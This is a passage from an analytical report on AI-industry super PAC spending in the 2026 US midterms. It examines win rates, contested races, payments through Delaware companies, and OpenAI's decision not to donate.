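Its supporters could answer that the spending was aimed mainly at other politicians. A legislator in Ohio considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that an industry group might spend millions against her in her next race. That threat could deter her even if the advertisements changed no votes in Manhattan. But she also knows that another group spent $15 million defending Bores, and nobody has shown that either group's spending changed how a legislator behaved.

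### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future had started the year with some easy victories. In the Texas primaries in March, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Trump had endorsed both, and both avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote. In North Carolina, American Mission spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won her primary by about five points.

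Public First chose closer contests. Its three candidates in Texas all went to run-offs, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly kept her party's nomination after the network's Democratic arm spent $1.62 million on her. Transformer concluded that Public First was spending where it might change a result, while Leading the Future was “claiming sure-fire winners as its own”.

A hypothetical dairy farmers' association backs ten candidates. It spends $50,000 on each of eight popular incumbents who would win without help, and $2 million on each of two candidates in close races. The eight incumbents win and the other two lose.

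The association spent $4 million of its $4.4 million, or 91 per cent, on candidates who lost, and it changed no result, but it can advertise a win rate of 80 per cent. A cheesemakers' group that backs ten candidates in evenly matched races and sees six of them win has a lower win rate, 60 per cent. It may have accomplished more, since chance alone would have given it about five wins, although six could easily be luck as well.

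Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, did something similar on a much larger scale. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent had backed losing candidates.

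Supporting a candidate who is certain to win can still benefit a donor. White thinks these groups do it partly to reward loyalty, and a grateful congresswoman may well take a donor's call. But she would have won anyway, so her victory isn't evidence that voters agree with the donor or that other politicians should fear the donor.

### The contested races in November

The crypto and AI industries together spent $250 million on the elections, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the day after the election, and $74.7 million went to the losing side. These losses are weak evidence about AI spending, because more than $64 million of that sum was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

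The table lists contested races in which AI groups spent money, using White's figures. For South Carolina, it also includes Stan's higher estimate.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's side: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
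| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: about $2 million for four Republicans | All four lost |

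Leading the Future's candidates lost both of their races in the table, while Public First got the result it wanted in two out of three. These races are too few to show much. In Nebraska, Public First's contribution was tiny compared with the $13.5 million that Fairshake spent against Ricketts's opponent.

The candidates' party explains the results better than AI money does. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. According to Stan, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races. Public First called the results “a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts”, but the same swing to the Democrats also defeated Marques, its own candidate in Alabama.

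AI was still an issue in some races. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham “Data Center Darline” and beat her. On the same night, voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow says opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. Support from an AI super PAC may therefore have hurt Graham more than the advertising helped her, although no one can separate that effect from the national swing to the Democrats.

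Most of Leading the Future's other general election money went to candidates in safe seats, who might be grateful for the support but didn't need it to win.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future also faced questions about where its money went. A super PAC has to name the people and firms it pays. But if it hires one company for $2 million, which then pays a pollster, a film crew and a television station, the public may see only the first payment.

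According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million since December. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million, coincidentally the same amount as The Intercept's total for the Bores race. These payments made up most of the network's 2026 expenses.

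In May, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about these payments, arguing that the law requires a campaign group to disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers it really pays. Shanna Ports, one of the Center's lawyers, told The Intercept that each company was supposedly providing so many kinds of service that it might be hiding the true suppliers, some of whom may not want to be named in the filings.

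Leading the Future told WIRED that its methods are legal, but it didn't respond to The Intercept. The payments alone don't prove that it broke the law, because a group can have an innocent reason to hire one firm to manage everything. In late October, the FEC didn't have enough members to act on the complaint.

If OpenAI had been a donor, reporters would have asked it about these companies. That would have been awkward, because in June OpenAI had told political groups to be honest about whom they represent. The episode somewhat supports Lehane's argument about control, since even a large donor may not want to answer for how a super PAC pays its bills.

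### Altman's interview and Lehane's second memo

Altman told Politico in October that AI companies' election spending wasn't working. He also said he understood why people felt so negative about AI, according to ИноСМИ. He thought the industry had to deal with the problems that actually worried them, and that many people in the industry showed no understanding of the situation.

According to Huxiu's condensed Chinese version of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman said he no longer donated to political candidates because AI was at the centre of a political storm and OpenAI was working more and more with the public sector. Asked about Brockman's message to staff, he said he hadn't read it closely. He also said he didn't know how to stop the political arms race and didn't have the power to do so.

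Altman's decision concerns his own money and, at least in this version, only gifts to candidates, so it doesn't bind OpenAI. His reason would apply just as well to the company, though, because OpenAI sells to the government and Altman personally does not. He also sounded less inclined to join the spending than he had in June, when he spoke of fighting back. He has a good deal of say over whether OpenAI takes part in the arms race, even if he may not be able to stop it.

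Lehane's second memo, *2028: The AI Election*, became public on 2 November, the day before the vote. Stanciuc describes it as advice for presidential candidates. Lehane expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 campaign and lists five questions that candidates should answer, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. He recommends a position between people who want AI to advance “without speed limits” and those who would leave it in the hands of “a self-appointed elite”.

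In much of the memo, Lehane warns about data centres. He writes that by early October one in five advertisements from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned them. He fears that Democrats will promise to halt construction and later regret it, and he compares such a promise to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of data centres, so he is also arguing for the company's interests.

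The memo cites polling in which 66 per cent of voters supported continued AI development and 24 per cent favoured a pause. Most of the supporters, 53 per cent of all voters, also wanted stronger safeguards. Lehane writes that he has seen or commissioned the polls himself, which is reason for some caution, but the results fit the company's move towards supporting regulation.

Stanciuc's account of the memo includes nothing about donations, and neither the memo nor Altman's interview changed OpenAI's position on them. Both suggest that the company still hoped to influence elections through arguments and policy proposals.

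### What OpenAI avoided and what it didn't

One reading of the year is that OpenAI was right to stay out. It kept its money, and the network it might have joined achieved little with its own. OpenAI also avoided a donor's responsibility for the attacks on Bores. Brockman's experience supports this reading, because the super PAC spent money in ways he disagreed with even though he had given it $25 million.

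These results don't show that OpenAI foresaw them when it made its decision in February. Fairshake had helped defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, and in early 2026 few people could have known that he would win back a seat in the Senate that November despite the crypto industry's spending against him. Lehane also didn't say in February that super PACs were a bad investment.

The other reading is that OpenAI suffered the drawbacks of political spending anyway, because people blamed it for Leading the Future. Journalists kept linking the two. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described AI super PACs as “backed by OpenAI and a16z” (Andreessen Horowitz). White's election report used a more defensible description of the network, “OpenAI- and Andreessen Horowitz-linked”.

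Around the time he met with Altman in June, Senator Bernie Sanders objected to the growing election spending of the AI industry as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman had acknowledged the damage in his June message to staff.

Polling provides only indirect evidence of the super PACs' effect. Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and The Intercept reported that about three quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had backed them. The Guardrails Alliance, which was campaigning against Leading the Future, paid for the survey. Outside a survey, voters often do not know about such backing, because the super PACs' advertisements tend to be about other subjects, such as drug companies or immigration.

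The survey suggests that AI super PACs are unpopular once people know about them. It doesn't show that voters associate them with OpenAI, and no published poll seems to have measured this. The evidence of damage to OpenAI's reputation comes from journalists, congressional staff and its own employees, who follow these matters far more closely than most voters.

Even if the harm to OpenAI was large, it came from Brockman's donations and Lehane's early advice, and a company donation would probably have increased it. OpenAI could at least tell its critics that it had given the network nothing. A donation would have deprived it of that answer and, judging by the November results, gained it very little.
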